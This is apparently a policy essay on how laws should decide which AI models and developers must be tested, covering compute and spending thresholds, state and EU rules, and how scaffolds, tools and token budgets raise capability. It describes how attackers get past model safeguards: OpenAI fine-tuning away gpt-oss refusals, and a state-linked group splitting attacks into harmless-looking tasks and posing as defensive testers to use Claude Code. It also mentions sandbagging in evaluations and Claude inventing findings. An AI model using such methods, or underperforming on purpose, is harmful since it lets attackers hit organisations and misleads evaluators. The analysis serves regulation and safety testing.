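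OpenAI's card describes its toughest hacking tests in similar detail. Astra ran in the standard Codex scaffold at the "Ultra" reasoning level, with web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that take on parts of the task). It broke into a browser after 29 hours, but experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound, since other scaffolds, longer runs or fine-tuning could reveal greater capabilities. It withholds the browser's name because the flaws may not have been fixed, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

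When OpenAI launched dots on September 29, it added an appendix to the card and reran several of Astra's safety tests in the new scaffold. Severe misbehaviour was about as rare as in Codex, at 0.84% on a set of deliberately difficult cases. OpenAI thought the new scaffold was reason enough to check some of its earlier results, even without a change to the weights.

Readers can still miss the configuration behind a headline figure. The hacking results in OpenAI's announcement of Astra's Critical rating come from Daybreak Blue, a configuration most customers don't have, as a note in the announcement explains. Developers can also get the configuration wrong. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench because it had misconfigured the original test. Because a developer can't disclose a mistake it hasn't noticed, a regulator relying on such reports would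 also need the test's logs and exact settings.

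## Attaching duties to the developer

Two companies supply all nine configurations of Fable, Mythos and Astra, and a law could regulate those companies directly, regardless of what they sell. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed this approach for the most advanced AI. A company's spending would determine whether the law applied to it, and its duties would cover its procedures as a whole, including how it trains and tests models, protects its secrets and vets its staff.

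### A spending test

The proposal's sample wording for a statute defines a "covered frontier developer" as any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means developing or training advanced models on large, diverse datasets so that they can solve problems in many fields about as well as a typical person or better.

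Suppose a company spends $1.3 billion in 2026 and $800 million in 2027. The law still covers it throughout 2027 because of its 2026 spending, but stops covering it in 2028 unless it plans to spend more than $1 billion that year. A start-up that plans to spend $2 billion in its first year is covered immediately, before it has trained anything.

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer this wording only as an illustration. Legislators could choose another figure or count only spending on compute. They could also write a hybrid, in which training one model with more than 10^26 FLOP brings a company under the law but the duties still cover all its risky activities.

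A company might try to split its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms are near the frontier that the trick would be obvious.

The definition of research is a bigger problem. It covers work meant to develop or train models, so a company that spent $2 billion on scaffolds and tools for a rented model could argue that none of it counted. Yet Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves object to model rules partly because scaffolding now accounts for some of what AI systems can do. Legislators could add work on agents to the definition, but they would have to decide how much ordinary software development to include.

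### Banks and pills

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. US law regulates drugs mostly one product at a time, and a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later. But a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, and US law regulates banks largely as institutions.

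The comparison works well for hosted agents. Anthropic, for example, made Claude Code worse three times in about six weeks without changing the weights. The comparison works less well for open weights, because once a company has published them, better procedures at the company can't make the existing copies safer, although other people can make them more dangerous.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a developer's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent without secret knowledge about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Separate tests might not raise alarm about either model, but a duty to manage the company's risks as a whole would cover what the two could do together.

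### Tests still need an object

Under a spending test, an official can decide once a year whether the law covers a company. Nobody has to count the training compute of each model, or decide whether Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model or two, before any duties apply.

The duties can also be written to avoid some of these questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could regularly report whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or deploying, and how it looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm. It wouldn't matter whether the developer called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

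Somebody still has to judge which gains are substantial, often before anyone has run the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that detecting and measuring new capabilities would remain difficult, but they argue that the law should at least not add a dispute about what counts as a new model.

Attaching duties to the developer is an improvement, but any hacking test must still be run on a particular system. A developer that reported "no dangerous hacking ability found" might have tested its agent with a small token budget, and AISI found that a small budget can hide much of what a model can do. The report would be of little use unless it stated the scaffold, tools and token budget used, so a rule for developers needs to require something like the configuration disclosures in system cards.

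If a law applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities, a developer could stay outside it by not looking for them. A spending test reduces the incentive not to look, because a company that spends enough is covered whatever it finds, though it may still prefer not to find something that would bring further duties.

### California combines two units

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) bases a company's duties on the model it trains. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

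The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. If a company trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and then uses 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26, which exceeds the threshold. A new scaffold or a larger inference budget does not add to the total. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a federal bill, has nearly the same rule.

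California then applies a test of company size. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The main duties divide up like this:

| Duty | Who owes it | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks | Large frontier developers | The company's procedures |
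| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | The company's own use of its frontier models |
| Publish a report with basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | Each new or "substantially modified" frontier model |
| Add summaries of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | The same models |
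| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Incidents involving their frontier models |

Revenue is a different measure from research spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan use. Their wording would fully cover a start-up that spends $2 billion on training and earns nothing. In California, if its model passes 10^26 operations, the same start-up would have to provide the basic report but not a framework. It would not face the Act's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation but apply only to large developers.

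### Who decides what "substantially modified" means?

The model report is due by the time the developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The Act's definitions don't include that phrase, but a large developer's framework must describe how the company decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so the company's answer has some legal force. But the company can revise that answer, provided it publishes any material revision and a justification within 30 days. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to write a framework, so neither the statute nor a published policy specifies when their reports are due.

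It is unclear whether a new scaffold could count. The California Legislature defines an "artificial intelligence model" in much the same words as the EU defines an AI *system*, which could include a scaffold. But the requirement that a foundation model be "trained on a broad data set" fits the weights much better than a scaffold. A cautious developer could settle this by listing in its framework the changes to tools, scaffolds and budgets that would require a new report, but the Act does not clearly require it to do so.

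The California Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The page doesn't list "substantially modified" among the definitions to review.

### New York and Illinois

New York first used a compute-based test to identify large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the 2026 amendment replaced it with California's $500 million revenue test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same 10^26 definition of a frontier model. It also leaves "substantially modified" to the developer's framework, although that framework must describe the company's approach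 "in detail". The act adds a duty that falls on the company alone, requiring a large developer to file a statement of its identity, owners and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state.

Illinois's SB 315 became law on July 6, 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, though many duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same compute and revenue tests and the same undefined phrase. It also requires a company statement like New York's and, from 2028, an annual independent audit of each large developer. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties and how good its internal controls are, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to test any model.

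Illinois therefore comes closest to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of supervising a company's procedures. In all three states, though, these duties apply only to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, the revenue test will increasingly determine which companies face the heavier duties.

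### The case for keeping compute

Arnold and Bernardo (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion a few months before Ball and Ramakrishnan. In a response to California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, the two Institute for Law & AI researchers, giving their own views rather than the institute's, preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-level thresholds "at present".

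Arnold and Bernardo argue that the special dangers of advanced models come from the models themselves, while the companies that make them vary widely. A threshold should be clear, measurable, hard to evade and related to the risk. Training compute meets all four criteria fairly well, since companies usually know its order of magnitude and can't easily build a top model without it. Like defenders of the EU's threshold, they would use compute only as a first filter, and would follow it with tests of the models' capabilities.

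Arnold and Bernardo also answer the o1-mini objection. They argue that extra inference helps, but that for any fixed amount of it, a model with more training compute tends to do better. However, users have different inference budgets. In AISI's hacking tests, a weaker model with a large token budget had a longer time horizon than the strongest models with a small one. This can't refute Arnold and Bernardo's claim, because AISI's comparison doesn't show how much training compute each model took. But it means that ranking models at equal budgets can mislead a regulator about what people will get from them.

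The two positions are closer than they look, because Arnold and Bernardo support lighter duties or exemptions for small businesses, and Ball and Ramakrishnan call a compute trigger with company-wide duties a sensible intermediate step. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which companies each test would fail to cover. A company could train one dangerous model for $300 million, publish the weights and stay well below a $1 billion spending threshold. A compute test would cover that company if the training run was large enough. But a company that got dangerous results from many small models might exceed the spending threshold without any model reaching the compute threshold.

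### A small firm with open weights

A hypothetical eight-person firm downloads an open-weight model that another company trained with 2×10^26 operations. The firm fine-tunes it with 10^23 operations, removes its refusals, adds a scaffold and a large inference budget, and sells an agent that breaks into computers. It spends $3 million in all.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would not cover this firm, whose spending is far below the threshold. California's SB 53 probably would not cover it either. The altered model may count as a frontier model, since the total computing power includes its original training. But the law's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the firm used a thousandth of the threshold amount.

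The original developer would have had to produce a report when it released the weights, because the Act's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or combine with software. That report could warn about what buyers might add, but not describe this particular agent, which didn't exist yet.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. Regulators could supervise a second group of companies if that group were small enough. Restrictions on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack. The California Legislature acknowledges the same gap, finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require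 another law.

How much this matters now depends on what open-weight models can do with good scaffolds and large budgets. On the chip-design tasks mentioned earlier, GLM-5.3 stayed well behind GPT-6 Astra even with three times the tokens. But an agent that can break into a poorly defended hospital is dangerous even if it doesn't match the best model.

### A large firm with an inventive customer

Suppose a large developer hosts a model, and a customer builds a much better scaffold for it, adds tools, and uses twenty times the usual inference budget. The resulting agent can carry out attacks that the developer never saw in its own tests.

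A developer rule handles this better because the large company stays under the law whatever its customers build. A regulator could require the company to watch for new abilities and report them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's periodic reports would cover the model, since the developer is still deploying it, but might not cover the customer's system. The developer would also need to know about the scaffold, but OpenAI's monitor can't always detect when several requests come from the same agent.

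Under SB 53, the customer's work wouldn't normally require the developer to issue a new model report. The developer hasn't deployed a modified version, and someone else's modifications don't count toward the developer's compute total. But if the agent caused a catastrophe, the developer would have to report it. The Act excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm, and here it clearly would have.

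The customer would not have to make any of the developer's reports, because it hasn't trained a frontier model. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) likewise advises businesses that the Illinois law isn't aimed at the AI tools most of them build or customise in-house. According to the New York State Senate's text of the amendment, New York's Act expressly allows a large developer to argue that another person was responsible for the harm, but it doesn't specify when that argument should succeed.

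## Counting enhancements that can be foreseen

A developer can't test an agent that a customer hasn't built yet, but it can often guess what customers will build. Some will write better scaffolds, connect more tools or pay for longer runs, and a few will use the result to attack people. A law could therefore require a model's first assessment to cover what the model could do after the enhancements people are likely to make. The duty would still attach to the model, but testers would have to look beyond the version the developer plans to release.

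### "Could be easily modified"

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applied this idea in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covered a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses if it exhibited, "or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

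If a cheap round of fine-tuning would give a model one of these abilities, its developer couldn't escape the definition by showing that the released version failed the tests. But the order didn't specify what "easily" meant, and a change that takes a university laboratory a week may be impossible for someone with one laptop.

It is also unclear whether adding a scaffold would have counted. The order defined an AI model as a component of an information system and defined an AI system separately. On a literal reading, a new scaffold modifies the system but not the model, so the phrase fits fine-tuning much better than it fits tools or inference budgets.

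Nobody had to settle these questions, because the order's reporting duties depended on training compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the order told the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, the duties covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A model below those thresholds didn't have to be reported, even if someone could easily make it dangerous. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

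Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 selects "covered frontier models" by their hacking ability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order gave agencies until August 1 to define that term. The agencies also had to develop a classified benchmarking process, so outsiders may never learn which scaffolds and budgets the testers use.

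### What the EU Code asks testers to match

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more detailed rules on likely enhancements. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, that helps providers comply with the AI Act. Its third part, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, is for providers of models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter's duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

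The chapter applies to models, not AI systems. But its second recital states that a risk assessment should include the system architecture, other software and computing resources that a model is likely to have in use, as far as these are "reasonably foreseeable". This lets the EU keep the legal duty tied to the model while making testers consider the rest of the agent.

Appendix 3.2 applies the principle to elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's best performance. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to make that effort sufficient and to stop a model from deliberately underperforming. The appendix mentions adjusting inference budgets, rate limits, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts, and it sets two minimum standards.

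Testers must first match the model's expected use. Suppose a company plans to sell a new model inside its own coding agent and knows customers run its older models in a popular open-source scaffold with web access. Unless it could rule out the second setup, it would have to test the new model with scaffolding and tools equivalent to both, even though someone else wrote the open-source scaffold.

The other minimum is to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, which depend on the scenario. A lone amateur may use only clever prompts, whereas a criminal gang might pay for fine-tuning and thousands of long runs. Signatories write the scenarios themselves, so they have some influence over how hard the tests are, but they can't leave out four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They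 must also describe their elicitation to the AI Office and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Good elicitation takes time and money. The Code requires testers to have enough compute for long runs, engineers who can fix bugs that lower the scores, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared eight developers' practices with the Code. It recorded flexible token limits in hacking tests and results over five attempts in some tests on weapons of mass destruction, so at least some of this elicitation was already happening.

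An exemption weakens the scheme somewhat. A provider doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, and the provider must know of no difference likely to increase the risk materially. AISI found that newer models gain more from large token budgets, and a lightweight benchmark could easily miss that gain. A provider might then honestly claim the exemption for a model that is more dangerous when given a large token budget.

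### OpenAI attacks its own model

OpenAI had already tried to simulate a well-funded attacker when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that attackers could fine-tune the models after release, when the company could no longer add safeguards or revoke access. It argues that testing should cover a reasonable range of the changes a malicious party could make.

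*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with a near-final version of the larger model. Developers of earlier open-weight models usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about a copy whose refusals someone has removed. OpenAI trained the refusals away with little loss of general ability, then trained the model to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking. It kept the altered versions private.

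The imagined attacker had technical skill, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't have built a comparable model from scratch. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Even $1 million would therefore buy about a quarter as much computing as the original training, far more than fine-tuning typically uses.

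OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered model was dangerous in absolute terms, and whether it was much more dangerous than models people could already download. To answer the first question, it compared the model with a version of its own o3 without the usual refusals. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

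Overall, the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both fields. On OpenAI's biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

For the second comparison, Wallace and colleagues tested the altered gpt-oss against three existing open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four in biology, but on most of the tests at least one existing model came close. It scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing on the SecureBio tests. The researchers didn't give the other models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get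 from those models and overstated how much of an advance gpt-oss was.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b didn't reach the High level in biology or hacking even after this fine-tuning. The results contributed to the decision to release the models. OpenAI had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the exercise was still much more informative than a test of the released version's behavior.

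OpenAI cut some of gpt-oss's biology training data roughly in half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI hadn't reduced in the same way. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a model lacks a capability because its developer removed related training data.

The study is weaker as a guide to later enhancements. OpenAI briefly tried scaffolding for hacking and found that it helped very little. Having several copies of the model vote on an answer didn't improve the biology results. These findings cover one model and the methods of mid-2025, so a regulator can't infer from them what someone could do with a 2026 scaffold and the same weights, which people can still download.

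Comparing a model with what is already available also lets every developer claim that its own release changes little, because each new open-weight model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last. After ten such releases, the total change could be large. OpenAI's comparison with o3 avoids this problem because the High level doesn't change when another company releases a model.

### Two enhancements that people did make

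In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had built its own orchestration software around Claude Code and connected it to ordinary security-testing tools through MCP. The software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and the operators told Claude they were doing defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them.

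A careful tester could have named nearly all the parts of this agent beforehand. MCP was a standard way to add tools, the security tools were easy to get, and state hackers are among the most obvious misusers. Dividing up the work was also a known method, since Wallace and colleagues mentioned in their August 2025 paper that an attacker could break a harmful request into safe-looking pieces.

The effect was harder to predict. According to the same paper, the best models still struggled to carry out complex cyber operations from start to finish, and Anthropic detected GTG-1002 the following month. The campaign doesn't prove that assessment wrong, because people directed it and Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented its findings. But Anthropic, which had expected such abilities to develop, was surprised by how quickly they did so at scale. Outsiders also can't easily check Anthropic's account,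 because the company published little technical evidence.

The other example comes from XBOW, a company that sells an automated hacking agent. In August 2025, XBOW claimed that GPT-5 performed far better in the company's agent than OpenAI's assessment of the model's hacking ability had suggested. XBOW said switching to GPT-5 roughly doubled the agent's performance.

This is a vendor's claim about its own product. XBOW compared its agent running GPT-5 with the same agent running earlier models. It did not rerun OpenAI's tests with a better scaffold. METR's null result with GPT-5 in Codex doesn't contradict the claim, since Codex isn't a specialised hacking agent. Kapoor and colleagues' results with specialised scaffolds make it plausible that XBOW's agent helped, whatever the size of the gain.

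XBOW's agent had already run on other companies' models before GPT-5 came out. Under Appendix 3.2, a signatory that knew about this and couldn't rule out a similar use of its new model would have to test the model with a scaffold of comparable quality, though not necessarily with XBOW's code. Matching that quality may be difficult for a company that doesn't specialise in hacking.

### Why the first assessment should include them

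The first argument for counting likely enhancements is that they cost little compared with the extra training they can replace. Inference is cheap too. At AISI's average price for a 50-million-token hacking run, $10,000 would buy about a thousand attempts. An assessment that ignores changes an ordinary criminal could make can't give much confidence that a model is safe.

People can also predict what kinds of enhancement will come. GTG-1002's agent combined tools, prompts and a scaffold, all of which Davidson and colleagues had listed two years earlier. They expected some kinds, such as choosing the most common of many answers, to have little room left for improvement, and others, such as tools and agent designs, to keep improving. A tester could reasonably allow for more improvement in the second group.

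Finally, the developer may have no later chance to act. This is true of published weights but only partly true of hosted models. Anthropic noticed the GTG-1002 campaign and banned the accounts, but only after the group had broken into some of its targets. Davidson and colleagues accept that developers who monitor how people use their models, and can block risky enhancements, may need less exhaustive testing beforehand. How much less should depend on how good the monitoring is.

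### Where to stop

Critics can object that likely enhancements have no natural limit. Given enough fine-tuning, tools and time, almost any model could become part of a dangerous agent. For example, someone could give a weak model a strong one as a tool. If the assessment counted everything the pair could do, the weak model would look as dangerous as the strong one.

Stating the attacker's budget, as OpenAI's study does, removes much of this difficulty. A regulator could set separate limits on money, skill and time for each kind of harm, since a government that wants secrets can spend more than a fraudster. Testers could also compare the enhanced agent with what the same attacker could build without the new model, and by that measure the weak model in the example would add almost nothing.

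Hindsight is a more serious problem. After an attack, every part of the attacker's agent looks predictable, and a regulator under public pressure may decide that the developer should have tested for it. But even if the developer knew that people would connect Claude to security tools, it may not have known how well the combination would work.

The remedy is to make developers write down their expectations. The Code already requires providers to report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold. A regulator could compare that list with what competent testers knew on the day of the assessment, and penalise a developer for omitting a common scaffold but not for failing to invent a new one. This still requires judgement, but the regulator would have a dated document to base it on.

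It may also seem unfair to hold a developer responsible for someone else's work. If XBOW's engineers make GPT-5 better at hacking, OpenAI has to pay for harder tests and may have to restrict the model, while XBOW collects the revenue. Honest customers could lose access because of what criminals might build. A small developer may be unable to afford to simulate an attack by a state, since even the attacker OpenAI imagined had a budget in the millions.

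One reply is that assessing a risk isn't the same as being liable for it. The developer is often the only party that can test the weights before release, and it profits from the companies that build on its model. The Code also encourages companies to share testing methods and allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized firms. These replies support a duty to test more strongly than a duty to withhold a model. If the only evidence of danger is a forecast about someone else's scaffold, restricting access to the riskiest uses seems fairer than blocking the release.

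### A safety margin in numbers

Even excellent tests find only what people can do with a model today. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend treating the result as a lower bound and keeping a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before the model reaches the level of concern. The Code similarly requires signatories to leave a margin for improvements after the assessment, abilities that the tests missed and safeguards that fail, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

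Anthropic used a simple version in 2023. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least 10% of its attempts, and a danger threshold as met if the model passed at least half of the tasks. For example, a model might attempt 20 tasks and succeed more than half the time on four, between 10% and half the time on seven, and less than 10% of the time on nine. If a pass required success more than half the time, the model would pass 20% of the tasks. Under Anthropic's rule, it would pass 11 tasks, or 55%, and meet the threshold.

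The lower bar makes sense because an attacker can try again. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. But a lower bar doesn't help with tasks the model can't do at all until someone gives it a new tool. Davidson and colleagues mention researchers who connected a model to robotic laboratory equipment, and retrying could not have replaced that equipment.

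A margin can also include an estimate of future gains. Suppose a regulator decides that an agent is too dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 hours. Testers measure a time horizon of 4 hours, using a good scaffold and the stated attacker's budget. They think the true figure could be 1.5 times as high, and that better scaffolds and tools will double it every six months. The horizon they should plan for after t months is

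4 × 1.5 × 2^(t/6) hours.

That gives 12 hours after six months and 24 hours after a year. The agent reaches the 16-hour limit after about eight and a half months. The developer could release the model for six months and then test it again, but it couldn't defend a year-long release without stronger safeguards.

The length of the approval period matters as much as the measurement. For approval to last six months, the measured horizon would have to be below about 5.3 hours, and for a year it would have to be below 2.7 hours. Fixing the period answers the objection that foresight has no limit. Six months would fit the Code's rules on updating reports, which set that interval for most leading models.

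The weakest number is the doubling time, which is invented for this example. METR and AISI publish trends across successive models, which would probably overstate how fast enhancements improve an existing model. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined enhancements bring diminishing returns, but they didn't know whether the total gain had a ceiling. A regulator would have to choose a figure for each kind of task and correct it as evidence came in. An allowance that suits hacking would be far too large for medical questions, where AISI found almost no gain from bigger budgets.

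Published weights don't fit this scheme well, because an attacker can wait until the six months are over. The developer would need a margin for as long as the model remained useful to attackers. Newer open-weight models may eventually make the old one irrelevant, but that offers little reassurance, because the safety of the first release would then depend on other companies publishing something at least as capable.

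## When the developer's own changes reopen an assessment

A safety margin allows for improvements that may come later, often from the developer. The developer can train its model further, give it a new tool or raise its default token budget at any time. A law has to specify which of these changes make the old assessment out of date and who decides.

### One model from the first training run

In the EU, a model that its developer updates is still the same model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main run on a large amount of data that builds its general abilities. Any later work on the model by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, is part of the same lifecycle, even if the model is already on the market.

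The Commission had considered a narrower definition. Under its April 2025 consultation text, a provider's own modifications, such as fine-tuning, could produce a new model, according to a comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). By July it had chosen the broad definition, explaining that developers distil, compress and merge models in so many connected steps that it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

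*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study written for the Commission's research centre, describes two ways to judge whether an altered model counts as a new one, based on how much its behaviour has changed. A regulator could test the original and altered versions extensively and compare their abilities or their individual answers. Or it could estimate the change from the computation and data used in the alteration, which takes less effort but only works if experiments show that these figures predict behaviour. Both methods need a threshold, which the study leaves to policymakers because there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one.

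The lifecycle rule avoids the problem by treating all versions from the same pre-training run as one model, whatever their names. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, are therefore one model. The provider has to keep the model's documentation up to date throughout. If the model is in the systemic-risk class, the provider must also assess and reduce its risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. An update never ends these duties, but the rule doesn't specify how much testing each update needs.

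### What can reopen a classification

Further training can change a model's class without making it a new model. Suppose a provider has trained a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and decides on March 1 to add a reinforcement-learning run of 2×10^24 FLOP. The total will be 1.1×10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold in Article 51, so the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and by March 15 at the latest, even if the run doesn't start until April.

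A provider that has obtained an exemption from the class must notify the Commission again if the facts behind it change substantially or are about to. The same applies if the provider learns that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

Providers can also ask for a reassessment, but only to have a model removed from the class. They must wait at least six months after the Commission designates the model and give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. One such reason might be that the leading models have advanced and the designated model no longer compares with them. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. These waiting periods limit only the provider's requests and don't set a schedule for retesting the model.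 The Commission can also designate a model that it previously exempted.

### Could a new tool reopen an exemption?

Suppose a provider's model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but is much less capable than the leading models. In its request for an exemption, the provider describes a chatbot with a short context window and no way to run code, and the Commission grants it. A year later, the provider puts the same weights into an agent with a shell tool and a memory that lets it work for days.

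The provider would probably have to notify the European Commission again. The duty covers any fact on which the decision was based, and the Commission doesn't limit those facts to the weights or the training compute. It strongly advises providers to describe expected tool use and context length because they may affect what the model can do.

The wording is open to dispute because a new tool matters only if the Commission relied on the old description, and the guidelines don't define "substantial". If a provider is already planning the agent but leaves tools out of its request because that seems safer, the Commission could say that its decision was based on substantially incomplete information.

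It is less certain whether a change to the inference budget reopens an assessment. The Commission doesn't list inference budgets among the details it wants, but it also asks for anything else that may affect capabilities. It could remove most of the doubt by writing the assumed tools, context length and token budget into each acceptance decision. The provider would then know which changes to report.

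This helps only with exempted models. A provider whose model is below the threshold can add a shell tool without notifying anyone, and a model already in the class stays in it.

### Updating the Model Report

For models in the class, the more useful trigger is in the EU's Code of Practice. A provider that has signed the Code's safety chapter must give the AI Office a Model Report, which includes its reasons for considering the model's systemic risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update the report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons.

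The Code's examples of reasons to reopen an assessment include a material change in the model's capabilities, its tendencies or what its surroundings allow it to do, whether the change comes from further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute. They also include a material change in how people use the model or build it into AI systems, a serious incident or near miss, and new evidence that the earlier tests were inaccurate.

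A provider that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Adding a shell tool can therefore delay a product launch in the EU, even though it doesn't create a new model.

Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, even without a major change. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and surroundings haven't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which they can define by time, training compute, inference compute or the tools the model has.

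The main weakness is the word "materially", because the provider is the first to judge what counts as material. The two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 required no extra training or new tool, and they reduced the number of output tokens. Such a change would still fall under the Code's general wording on capabilities, but a provider that used the examples as a checklist could miss it.

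In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission expects a provider that hasn't signed the Code to report to the AI Office on how else it intends to comply with the Act. The provider could propose different triggers, and the AI Office would have to decide whether they were good enough.

### The developers' own triggers

Before any of these laws applied, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods, so doubling training efficiency counts the same as doubling the compute.

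In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the interval from three months to six, saying the shorter one had led its staff to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. It used calendar time for fine-tuning and other elicitation methods because it couldn't measure well how much they added. The rule is crude, but it doesn't require anyone to notice that a particular scaffold was important.

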